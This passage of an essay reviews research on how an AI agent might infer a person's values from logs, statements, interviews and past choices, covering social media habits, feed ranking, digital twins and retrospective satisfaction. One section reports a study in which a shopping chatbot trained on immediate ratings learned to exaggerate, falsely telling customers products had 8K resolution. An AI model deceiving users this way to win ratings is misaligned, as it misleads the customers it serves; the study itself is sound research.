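*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment on how much social media use people would rather avoid. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that timed their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

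Other participants could set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89 percent did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for a tool that locks them out.

The researchers used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That figure depends on the model as well as the measurements. The participants were volunteers who had answered Facebook advertisements, but the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American adults. The researchers also helped participants choose their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect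 without that help.

Ana's agent couldn't just subtract a third from her screen time, because people differ too much. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones. Allcott and colleagues also note that people can use something more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. If Ana has set herself a limit of half an hour, the log also records that limit, which is better evidence of how long she wants to spend than the hours she actually spends.

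### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform could make this problem worse even if it wanted only to please its users. The paper models each person as having an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app.

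Suppose Ana is watching short videos. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to her reflective self, while that self still wants to watch
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere
- q is the probability, after each video, that her reflective self wants another
- p is the probability that a video hooks her impulsive self, which then starts the next one whatever her reflective self wants

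Her reflective self wants 1 / (1 − q) videos on average. After that, she keeps watching until a video fails to hook her, which adds p / (1 − p) more. Her reflective self gets nothing from the extra videos and loses W on each. On average, this gives:

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

reflective self's gain = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

Now let W be 1 and v be 3. On the original feed, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, so Ana wants five videos and watches six. She gains 2 on each of the first five and loses 1 on the sixth, for a total of 9. The table compares this feed with two possible redesigns.

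| Feed | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Reflective self's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer, and somewhat harder to leave | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

Both redesigns raise Ana's average session from 6 videos to 14, but one nearly wipes out her gain while the other nearly doubles it. A platform that measured only viewing time would rate them equally good. Looking at individual sessions wouldn't help either, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged.

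If the platform made the first redesign even stickier, raising p to 0.95, Ana would watch 19 unwanted videos for every five she wanted. Her reflective self would expect opening the app to leave her worse off, so she would stay away. Her viewing time would rise with each change and then drop to zero. She would have quit because she couldn't stop watching, but an agent that saw no visits in her log might conclude that the videos bored her.

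In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, and they describe the impulsive self as getting in the way of those preferences. If Ana laughed at all nine unwanted videos on the stickier feed, her gain would still be 1, because the formula doesn't count that enjoyment. Since the model assumes the laughter doesn't count, it can't be used to argue against someone who thinks it should. It does show what follows if we trust a person's considered judgment, as Watson would.

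In the model, however, not every impulse is harmful. The paper compares some content to potato chips and some to salad, and a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl does no harm. If the videos Ana finds hardest to stop watching are also the ones she thinks most worth watching, making the feed somewhat harder to leave can increase her gain, at least up to a point.

### What X chose to show

A log of what someone read online also depends on what the platform showed them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each user followed and from their "For You" feed, which X's software ranks. The users completed a questionnaire on the nineteen Schwartz values, and a language model rated which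 values each post expressed, using the method from the group's earlier work on how readers interpret posts.

The researchers ranked the values by how much each user cared about them, and compared this with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the user followed. The average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values. The researchers then looked at which of those posts the software was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed, and found a correlation of −0.15 with users' values. The software tended to promote posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and to hold back posts about caring and being dependable.

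A correlation of −0.15 means that how highly the feed ranked values was only weakly, and slightly negatively, related to how important users considered them. The estimate also pools users, so it describes how the feed ranked each value in general more than how it was tailored to any one person. An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, also found that Twitter's ranking didn't serve users' stated preferences.

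To find out why this happened, the researchers recorded how users responded to posts over the next 24 hours.

| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly matched them at all. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of responses. But according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its software could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Roughly speaking, the software estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in each way, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

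score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a feed ranks posts by the responses it predicts, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A friend's post about a school fair has a 10 percent chance of getting a like from Ana and a 1 percent chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.37. A politician's insult about working mothers has a 1 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 1.36 and appears first. If Ana replies that the politician should be ashamed, the log records her reply the same way it would record one congratulating the school. The software then predicts more replies to insults and shows her more of them. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says that platforms misread angry responses as a desire for more of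 the same.

But Ana's angry reply is evidence of what she values. People rarely argue with strangers about things they don't care about, and an agent that read her words would learn that she cares about how people treat working mothers. The ranking is wrong to count her reply as a sign that she wants to see more insults.

There is little evidence that replies cause the mismatch. The lower rows of the table are based on 961 responses from only 149 people, and at 6.8 percent, about 65 of those responses would have been replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence for the mismatch itself is stronger. In a second study, planned in advance, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

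X has also changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study by confirming that the software's predictions of replies had been the largest source of anger-provoking posts, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said X had recently begun to favor replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut such posts by an order of magnitude.

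The strong result for reposts may slightly overstate how well the log reveals what people value. A user's followers see what they repost, whereas X had hidden likes from most other users a few months before the study. People may repost things partly to show what they stand for. If so, the match between reposts and questionnaire answers is partly a match between two forms of self-presentation.

### Audiences and gaps

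Even a search log can acquire an audience, though it usually has none. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US government's surveillance of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after the leaks were published. Views had been rising, but they dropped abruptly that June and then kept falling. Reading such articles is legal, and most readers presumably had innocent reasons, but many seem to have worried about how it would look.

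The counts combine all readers, so they don't show who stopped reading or whether those people looked elsewhere. But they suggest that an agent shouldn't treat the absence of a search as a lack of interest. For example, if Ana's employer owns her phone, she may use her sister's phone to look up her right to refuse weekend work.

Logs can also record other people's actions. If Ana's son uses her account to watch cartoons every afternoon, the cartoons will outnumber the two films she chose that month. If she and her husband share a grocery account, the order history shows what they agreed on, or what the person placing the order remembered.

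Much of life also leaves no record. In Wood and colleagues' diaries, 44 percent of what students in the larger study were doing involved other people, and the most habitual activities included washing, dressing, going to bed and getting up. A phone captures little of this. The app in Allcott and colleagues' experiment measured only phone use, so if someone closed Facebook on their phone and opened it on a laptop, the app would have missed the laptop use.

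These gaps affect some values more than others. Somebody who spends Sundays reading to their father leaves almost no trace of it, while ten minutes of online shopping leaves dozens of log entries. An agent that counted entries would conclude that the person cares more about shopping than about reading to their father. The memoir or a passing remark may be the only evidence of the reading.

### Which of these faults more data would cure

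A longer log helps when the person's circumstances vary. If Ana buys small packs only in the last week of the month, a year of receipts will probably reveal that she is short of money. The agent needs a change of setting to identify a habit. More records of the same commute would add little, but two weeks in another city might show what Ana has for lunch when her usual café isn't on the way. The agent may be able to separate her viewing from her son's by the time of day, or she can tell it who watched what.

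Defaults are harder to account for, because most people see a particular default only once. A company could randomly assign people different defaults, as Johnson and Goldstein did, and measure the average effect on their choices. Ana's agent could then estimate how little to infer from a box she left unchanged, but not what she would have chosen without the default.

More viewing data can't reveal how much of Ana's viewing was due to temptation, because the two redesigned feeds would look the same in the log even after a million sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of a different kind of data, for example by asking people after a session whether they were happy with how they spent the time, or how long they had wanted to stay. If Ana says she wanted five videos and the log shows fourteen, her agent can tell which feed she was on. For the reason Armstrong and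 Mindermann gave, the agent can't learn from any record of her behavior whether to treat the other nine as a mistake.

Collecting more of the same data won't fill the gaps either. A microphone, a location history or a camera might, and an agent with all three would have a record of the Sundays with the father. But Penney's results suggest that people avoid some activities when they know they are being watched, so the record could have other gaps. If Ana's agent recorded every screen and conversation, she might stop looking up employment lawyers. The agent could do better by letting her pause the recording whenever she likes and treating those hours as unknown, rather than assuming she did nothing that mattered to her.

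## Which source better predicts what a person chooses

What a person says and the log of what they do can both mislead, but a source with obvious faults may still be the more useful one. One way to compare them is to give one agent a person's stated wants and another a record of that person's past choices, then see which agent better predicts the person's next choice.

### Instructions and past choices

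Ellis and Huang compared the two sources directly. First, 267 American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times, knowing that an AI agent might later use these choices to pick lotteries that paid them real money. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. They didn't know that the researchers would score the agents against these last choices, so they had no reason to make them match their instructions.

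The researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
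| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices, without Claude | 75% |

The agent predicted better from the choices than from the instructions. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. Most of the agent's success didn't depend on knowing anything about the individual, since it got 65 percent right from the lotteries alone. The instructions added 6 percentage points to that, and the choices added 9.

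An agent may need only a few choices to learn how much risk its principal will accept, provided those choices are informative. When one lottery is clearly better, almost everyone picks it, so that choice reveals little about the person. Two choices between closely matched lotteries were as informative as the written instructions. Further choices helped, but by less each time.

The instructions that Claude wrote help explain why people's own instructions did worse. Claude had the same 13 choices and the same guidance as the participants, and its instructions predicted the new choices about as well as those 13 choices did. So written instructions can contain the information needed, but people have trouble putting it into words. They wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546. They were five times as likely as Claude to use words like "highest" and "chance", and Claude was seven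 times as likely as they were to use "expected" and "value". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote instructions that did no better than people's own, although it predicted 74 percent of choices when it worked from Claude's instructions.

Some preferences are hard to state because they don't follow a simple rule. Suppose somebody prefers a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40. If they weigh how much they would like each prize by its probability, as expected utility theory assumes, they should also prefer a 25 percent chance of $30 to a 20 percent chance of $40, because the second pair only divides both chances of winning by four:

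if u($30) > 0.8 × u($40), then 0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40)

But people often take the certain $30 and then the 20 percent chance of $40. The economist Maurice Allais described this kind of pattern in 1953. Someone who chooses this way and writes "I prefer the safer option" has described only one of their two choices. Ellis and Huang gave each person four opportunities to show such a pattern. Each pattern a person showed lowered the accuracy of predictions based on their instructions by 4.1 points, but lowered the accuracy of those based on their choices by only 2.6. For people who showed none, the two sources predicted choices about equally well.

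### When the instructions and choices disagree

The agent with the instructions and the agent with the choices made different predictions for a quarter of the questions. Each question offered two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right each time. We can calculate from the overall difference in accuracy that the agent with the choices was right in about 57 percent of these cases.

The researchers also gave a third agent both sources. When the sources conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang say this fits what they know of how the two companies train their models, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. When people connect an assistant to their email and tell it what they want, their choice of model may determine how much weight their instructions get.

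The researchers report that the choices gave better predictions for 46 percent of people, the instructions for 28 percent, and the two tied for 27 percent. However, 13 questions are too few to say much about any one person. If the choices had the same 57 percent advantage in conflicts for everybody, and the conflicts fell at random, chance alone would produce a split of roughly 48, 30 and 22 percent. The split is therefore weak evidence that some people are better at stating their preferences and others at showing them. The results for Allais patterns are better evidence, because they link the difference to something the researchers measured separately.

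Participants also had to say which of the two agents should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that did better, which isn't significantly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most (82 percent) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. They also greatly overestimated how much the agents' performance differed. They may have chosen poorly partly because luck mostly decided which agent did better, which made the better one hard to predict. Still, if Ana says an agent would learn more from her instructions than from her history, the agent shouldn't assume she is right.

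### Essays about values

Lottery choices are easy to score, but they involve few of the things people call their values. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 people to write for six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also completed the Schwartz Value Survey.

Boyd and colleagues used software to group words that tended to occur together, and found 16 themes in the essays on values (such as faith, honesty and work) and 27 in the essays on activities (such as chores, gaming and pet care). They counted a value and an activity as linked if the link explained at least 1 percent of the variation. The values people wrote about were linked to 14 of the 27 activity themes, while their questionnaire scores were linked to only 6. The researchers found a similar pattern in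 the status updates of more than 130,000 Facebook users, about 1,260 of whom had taken the questionnaire.

Some researchers conclude that asking people what matters to them is more informative than asking them to rate a fixed list. For example, one participant's questionnaire scores showed no especially strong values, but they wrote clearly about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive.

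The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the 14 to 6 result. A link that explains 1 percent of the variation is a correlation of only 0.1, and the essays had more chances to produce one because they had 16 themes to the questionnaire's ten values. Participants also described their own activities. A person who likes writing about family may mention their children in both essays, while somebody who spends just as much time with their children writes about work in both. The essays would then predict each other without predicting how much time either person spent with their children. The study therefore compares two kinds of self-report, and the essays have an advantage because the outcome was also measured from an essay.

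### A month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty young adults chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend and whose instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics from rodeos to burnout. A model then read each person's messages and tried to answer the 57 questions of Schwartz's values questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, as that person would. The researchers compared its answers with the participant's own. They call their method for studying such inferences and people's reactions to them the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

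On the six-point scale, the model's answer matched the participant's 30 percent of the time and was within one point 64 percent of the time. Random answers would be within one point at most half the time. For independence of thought, the model was within one point 75 percent of the time, but its weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.01. This can happen when nearly everybody rates a value highly, because a model can get close to everyone's answer without telling people apart. Weighted kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

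Some of the model's errors were systematic. It overestimated self-direction, underestimated tradition, and tended to treat silence as indifference. One participant had never discussed national security with Day, so the model rated the importance of a stable country to him as 2, while he had rated it 5. When he read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, he started to agree. An agent that shows people their inferred values and asks them to correct mistakes can therefore persuade them to abandon a correct answer.

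In other cases, the model read too much into a detail. It treated a cheap but good kebab as evidence that a participant didn't care about being wealthy. It also confused feeling ashamed with caring about public image. When a woman said she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, the model inferred that avoiding public shame was extremely important to her. She considered it only slightly important because she didn't much care what other people thought.

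In a blind comparison, 15 of 20 participants thought a chart of their own questionnaire answers represented them better than a chart of the model's answers. That is some evidence for the questionnaire, but people may be recognizing their own description of themselves. Two of the five who preferred the model's chart had reasons to distrust their own answers. One had misread some questions, and the other said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale.

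Yun and colleagues also had a model answer new questions in each participant's voice, based either on a month of chats or on the person's 19 questionnaire scores. Participants rated how much the answers sounded like them on a scale up to 6. On questions they had written themselves, the chat-based answers averaged 4.83 and the score-based answers 4.62. On a question about wealth, the score-based answers did slightly better (4.85 compared with 4.80). The questionnaire scores therefore worked nearly as well as the chats. But the ratings reflect tone as well as substance, and the model could have copied a participant's writing style from the chats.

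### Two-hour interviews

A person who won't write an essay may still talk for two hours if asked good questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took a Big Five personality test and answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They then played economic games for money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger.

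Park and colleagues had a language model answer the same questions they gave participants, responding as each participant would. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original version of the study found that agents built from interviews matched participants' survey answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70 percent. The team has since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared more kinds of information.

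| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
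| *The person's own answers two weeks apart* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The short self-description, a paragraph people wrote about their background and personality, predicted their survey answers no better than their age, race and politics did, and hardly better than giving everyone the sample's most common answer (59.3 percent). Such a paragraph apparently leaves out most of what a good interviewer would learn. The interview doesn't need to last two hours, however, since a random fifth of the transcript still gave 67.1 percent.

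Interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what people did with money in the games. No version did meaningfully better than predicting the sample average for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act on their values when money or reputation is at stake. The model also chose to maximize money more often than people do, and giving it more information about a person didn't correct this.

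For both game choices and survey answers, the best predictor was the same measurement taken earlier. The last row of the table shows that a person's choice in the same game two weeks earlier predicted their choice better (0.21) than anything the model produced. Similarly, a person's earlier answer to the same survey question predicted their answer better than the interview did. The game result gives some support to the idea that only past choices can predict choices, but survey answers followed the same pattern, and the researchers didn't test whether choices in one game would have helped predict choices in another.

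### Digital twins built from posts and questionnaires

In this field, a digital twin is a model that answers new questions as one particular person would. Researchers have built twins from several kinds of data, including the memoirs in *Beyond Recall*. To judge a twin, we need to know how well a model could answer as the person would without any information about them.

A language model can predict people's choices rather well without knowing anything about them individually. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other respects, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Two people shown the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. Without any information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched their choice about 66 percent of the time,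 or 68 percent when it could reason first. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice only 74 percent of the time, from which Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30 percent of the time. An agent that knew somebody's preferences perfectly would still get about half of those random answers right, so it could match about 85 percent of choices. Knowing the individual could therefore add up to 17 points to the model's 68 percent on questions like these. But telling the model each person's age, family and attitudes to matters such as money, work and risk did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

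A twin can also look accurate without capturing the individual. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from people's earlier survey answers. The twins were 68 to 72 percent accurate across 17 tasks, depending on the language model. But for individual questions, most of the correlations across people between the twins' answers and the real answers were below 0.3. For about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than random answers would give.

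The kind of information mattered more than the amount. Digital twins that Zhang and Ma gave only the answers most relevant to personality predicted it nearly as well as twins given all the information. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about a dataset with 500 questions per person. Its method selects which of a person's answers should affect a given prediction, and in which direction.

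Social media posts seem to be a poor basis for a digital twin. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers. GPT-4's openness scores, for example, were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.58 without them. The error was also uneven, at about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. GPT-4 seems to have assumed that everyone was fairly open. An agent like this would do worst for unusual people, who most need it to be accurate about them individually.

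In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's actual trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 used the scores most consistently, especially those for extraversion and neuroticism. This comes close to giving the model the answers, so it doesn't show that trait scores are a better source. It suggests that GPT-4's main difficulty was inferring what someone was like from their posts, rather than acting on a description of them. All four models are old, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts. But posts cover only what people chose to share, while an interviewer can ask about other things.

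Other researchers train models on choices instead of descriptions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Centaur, a model trained on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training made it better at predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data, including in new kinds of tasks. This shows that a model can learn a great deal about people in general from their choices, but not how much an agent could learn about Ana from her own record.

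### Risk-taking

In the lottery experiment, the choices the agents had to predict closely resembled the ones they had seen. Research on risk suggests that behavior in one task predicts behavior elsewhere much less well. Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 measures of people's willingness to take risks. Some were questions about how people feel about risk or how often they do risky things, and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that earns more money until it bursts. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports that a general factor explained about half of the variation the measures captured, but that a substantial gap remained between what people said and how they behaved in the tasks.

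The tasks also agreed poorly with each other, as *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* notes, so someone who takes risks in the balloon task may avoid them in lotteries. Results on the same task weren't very stable over time either. When some of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their first and second scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85, higher than for any single task, according to *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 358 measures, where both kinds of self-report were considerably more stable than the behavioral tasks.

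Stability isn't the same as accuracy, since a person can give the same wrong answer for years. But instability limits how well a measure can predict anything. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between two uses of it on the same people, then:

highest possible correlation with anything else = √reliability

A measure with a reliability of 0.85 can correlate at most 0.92 with what it is supposed to predict, while a task with a reliability of 0.40 (an invented figure) can reach only 0.63, even if it measures exactly the right thing.

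These results do not show that self-reports beat behavioral traces in general. Ten minutes with a virtual balloon is a much smaller sample of behavior than five years of bank statements. People's answers about how often they do risky things are also evidence of behavior, though they rely on memory. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* reports that how people feel about risk in general is not a good guide to how often they take risks. So an agent choosing Ana's insurance shouldn't rely on a lottery game she once played or on her remark that she is a cautious person. Her past insurance choices would be better evidence, if she has made any and knew what she was buying.

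### What people know best about themselves

Whether to trust people's descriptions of themselves may also depend on what they are describing. Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) compared how accurately people and those around them judge personality. Her model predicts that people are the better judges of their own traits when these are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. It predicts that others are better judges of very flattering or unflattering traits, because people have so much at stake in how they see themselves.

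In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she adds that these motives don't always make people too positive. In her results for intelligence and looks, which she describes for the Association for Psychological Science, some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so their ratings had almost no relationship to their actual intelligence or looks. Their friends and relatives were often even more generous, but still gave higher ratings to people who were smarter or better looking. As with reports of phone use, an agent can't correct for such errors by assuming that everyone errs in the same direction.

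Later research on abilities partly fits this model. According to *Believing in one's abilities*, other people were often better judges of someone's verbal intelligence, while people mostly knew better than others how well they understood themselves and got along with people. For numerical ability and creativity, self-judgments and other people's judgments were often both at least somewhat accurate.

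Vazire studied traits rather than values, and she compared people's judgments of themselves with those of their friends and relatives, not with logs. But friends form their opinions largely by watching what someone does, so her results may apply to an agent that does the same. If Ana says that she dreads Sunday evenings before a shift, her agent should probably believe her, because her calendar can't show dread. If she says that she is unusually generous, it should look at what she has given, because she would like that to be true. Many values raise both problems. Other people can't fully see how much Ana cares about honesty, but she would also like to believe that she cares about it a lot, so no one source is clearly best for a value like that.

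### Why predicting choices favors records of choices

Park and colleagues suggest that surveys may have predicted attitudes well in their study because that is "like predicting like". The same applies when past choices predict later ones. Suppose Ana says yes whenever her manager asks her in person to work a weekend. Her past replies help predict her next one because the same habit affects both, even if the habit has nothing to do with what she values. Her statement that she wants her weekends free is a worse predictor because it doesn't reflect the habit.

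A simple model shows how large this effect can be:

choice = value + circumstances + chance

statement = value + error

Here, "circumstances" means any lasting influence on Ana's choices other than her values, such as a habit, a default or pressure from her manager. Assume that the parts are independent, that value, circumstances and chance each have a variance of 1, and that her statements are more reliable, with an error variance of 0.5. These invented figures give the following correlations.

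| Source | With what she values | With a new choice in the same circumstances | With a new choice in different circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past choice | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A statement | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The statement is the better measure of Ana's values in this example. But her past choice predicts her next one much better when the circumstances stay the same. The statement predicts better only when they change, such as when a new manager takes over and asks by text. If the statement had larger errors, the past choice could predict better in all three columns, and a test that never varied the circumstances couldn't distinguish these two cases.

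Ellis and Huang's test has this limitation because they designed the second set of lotteries to resemble the first, and people chose from both in one session. That should have favored the choices, yet their lead was only three points. On the other hand, choosing a lottery on a screen involves few habits and no manager, so circumstances may have added little to that lead. A stronger test would have agents learn from a person's choices and instructions at home, then predict what that person does after moving to another city or after their income doubles.

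Some tests are biased the other way, in favor of what people say. Boyd and colleagues tested essays against essays, and Yun and colleagues tested their model against a questionnaire. Both used what people said as the standard, so neither could show that such statements are misleading.

Even a test in new circumstances would score the agents on what people did, including anything they did by mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when someone gives in to temptation or tries to look good, it may be unclear which choice reflects their true preferences. In one of Zhang and Ma's scenarios, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, but with most of the language models, fewer than 10 percent of the twins did. These are serious prediction errors, but if the twins were deciding on people's behalf, their choices might be errors or improvements, depending on whether the people who refused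 would stand by their reasons.

Allais patterns are a milder case. An agent that learned from someone's choices would, like that person, take the certain $30 in one choice and the 20 percent chance of $40 in the other. This serves the person well if they like certainty for its own sake, but it copies a mistake if they would be embarrassed to have the inconsistency pointed out. The agent's score for matching their choices would be the same either way.

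## Which source leaves people better served by their own judgment

One test of a value model is whether it predicts a person's choices. Another is to ask the person, once they have seen the results of what the agent did, whether they are glad it did it. Their approval is called retrospective endorsement, and an agent can get it even if it predicts choices badly. If Ana's agent declines a shift she would have accepted, it has failed to predict her choice, but she may be grateful by Sunday evening.

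*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on the software that recommends posts, films and products, argues that informed, deliberate and perhaps retrospective judgments are better than immediate ones. It notes that many people say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect, and suggests showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how happy they are with it. Some technology companies have tried versions of this, sometimes calling it "the regret test".

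### Judgments before and after the outcome

The answer can depend heavily on when people are asked. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on satisfaction ratings, which a language model supplied in place of customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase and its result.

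Two hundred people then each used one of the chatbots in a simulated shop, where they had to find a product that met a specific requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

| Ratings the chatbot learned from | Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | Satisfaction after the outcome | Regret |
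|---|---|---|---|
| Given straight away | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, customers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. But the first chatbot had learned to please people by exaggerating. In one example, it said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. An agent that asks Ana for a rating as soon as it has booked her holiday will mostly learn how good the holiday sounds to her.

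These shoppers had a clear standard, because the researchers had told them what to look for. It is harder to say whether an evening or a weekend went well, so people may instead judge it by how they think they ought to spend their time.

### Actual and ideal preferences

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people are happier with what they want or with what they would like to want, which it calls their ideal preferences. An ideal preference is close to Frankfurt's second-order desire.

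The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles. People rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, on a 100-point scale. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers trained software to use the read-now and save-for-later answers about 42 of the articles to predict the actual and ideal ratings of the other ten.

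In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the 42 posts. The software then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each person. The researchers randomly assigned whether this was the article the person would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random draw from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone then read the recommended article, so the researchers could compare everyone's reactions.

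Often the actual and ideal recommendations were the same article. The main comparison therefore covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed.

| Outcome | Recommendation based on actual preferences | Recommendation based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
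| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and both kinds of recommendation beat random ones on every measure. People enjoyed the ideal articles less but still felt better off for having read them. When asked about using the service again, people could weigh enjoyment against everything else, and the advantage of the ideal articles was 0.18 points, compared with 0.71 for feeling better off.

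The "actual" preferences were also self-reports, so the experiment can't show how either set of preferences would perform against a log of what people read. The ten articles weren't typical, because the researchers chose them for the large gaps between people's actual and ideal ratings.

The software may not have learned much about each person's own ideals, either. In the first group, the article with the highest average ideal rating scored 65.1, while the articles the software picked for each individual scored 68.3. Tailoring added only about three points out of 100. The ideal recommendations leaned toward personal finance tips and the actual ones toward a paternity scandal. An editor who gave everyone the finance article might have produced much of the same benefit.

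### What users thought of Twitter's choices

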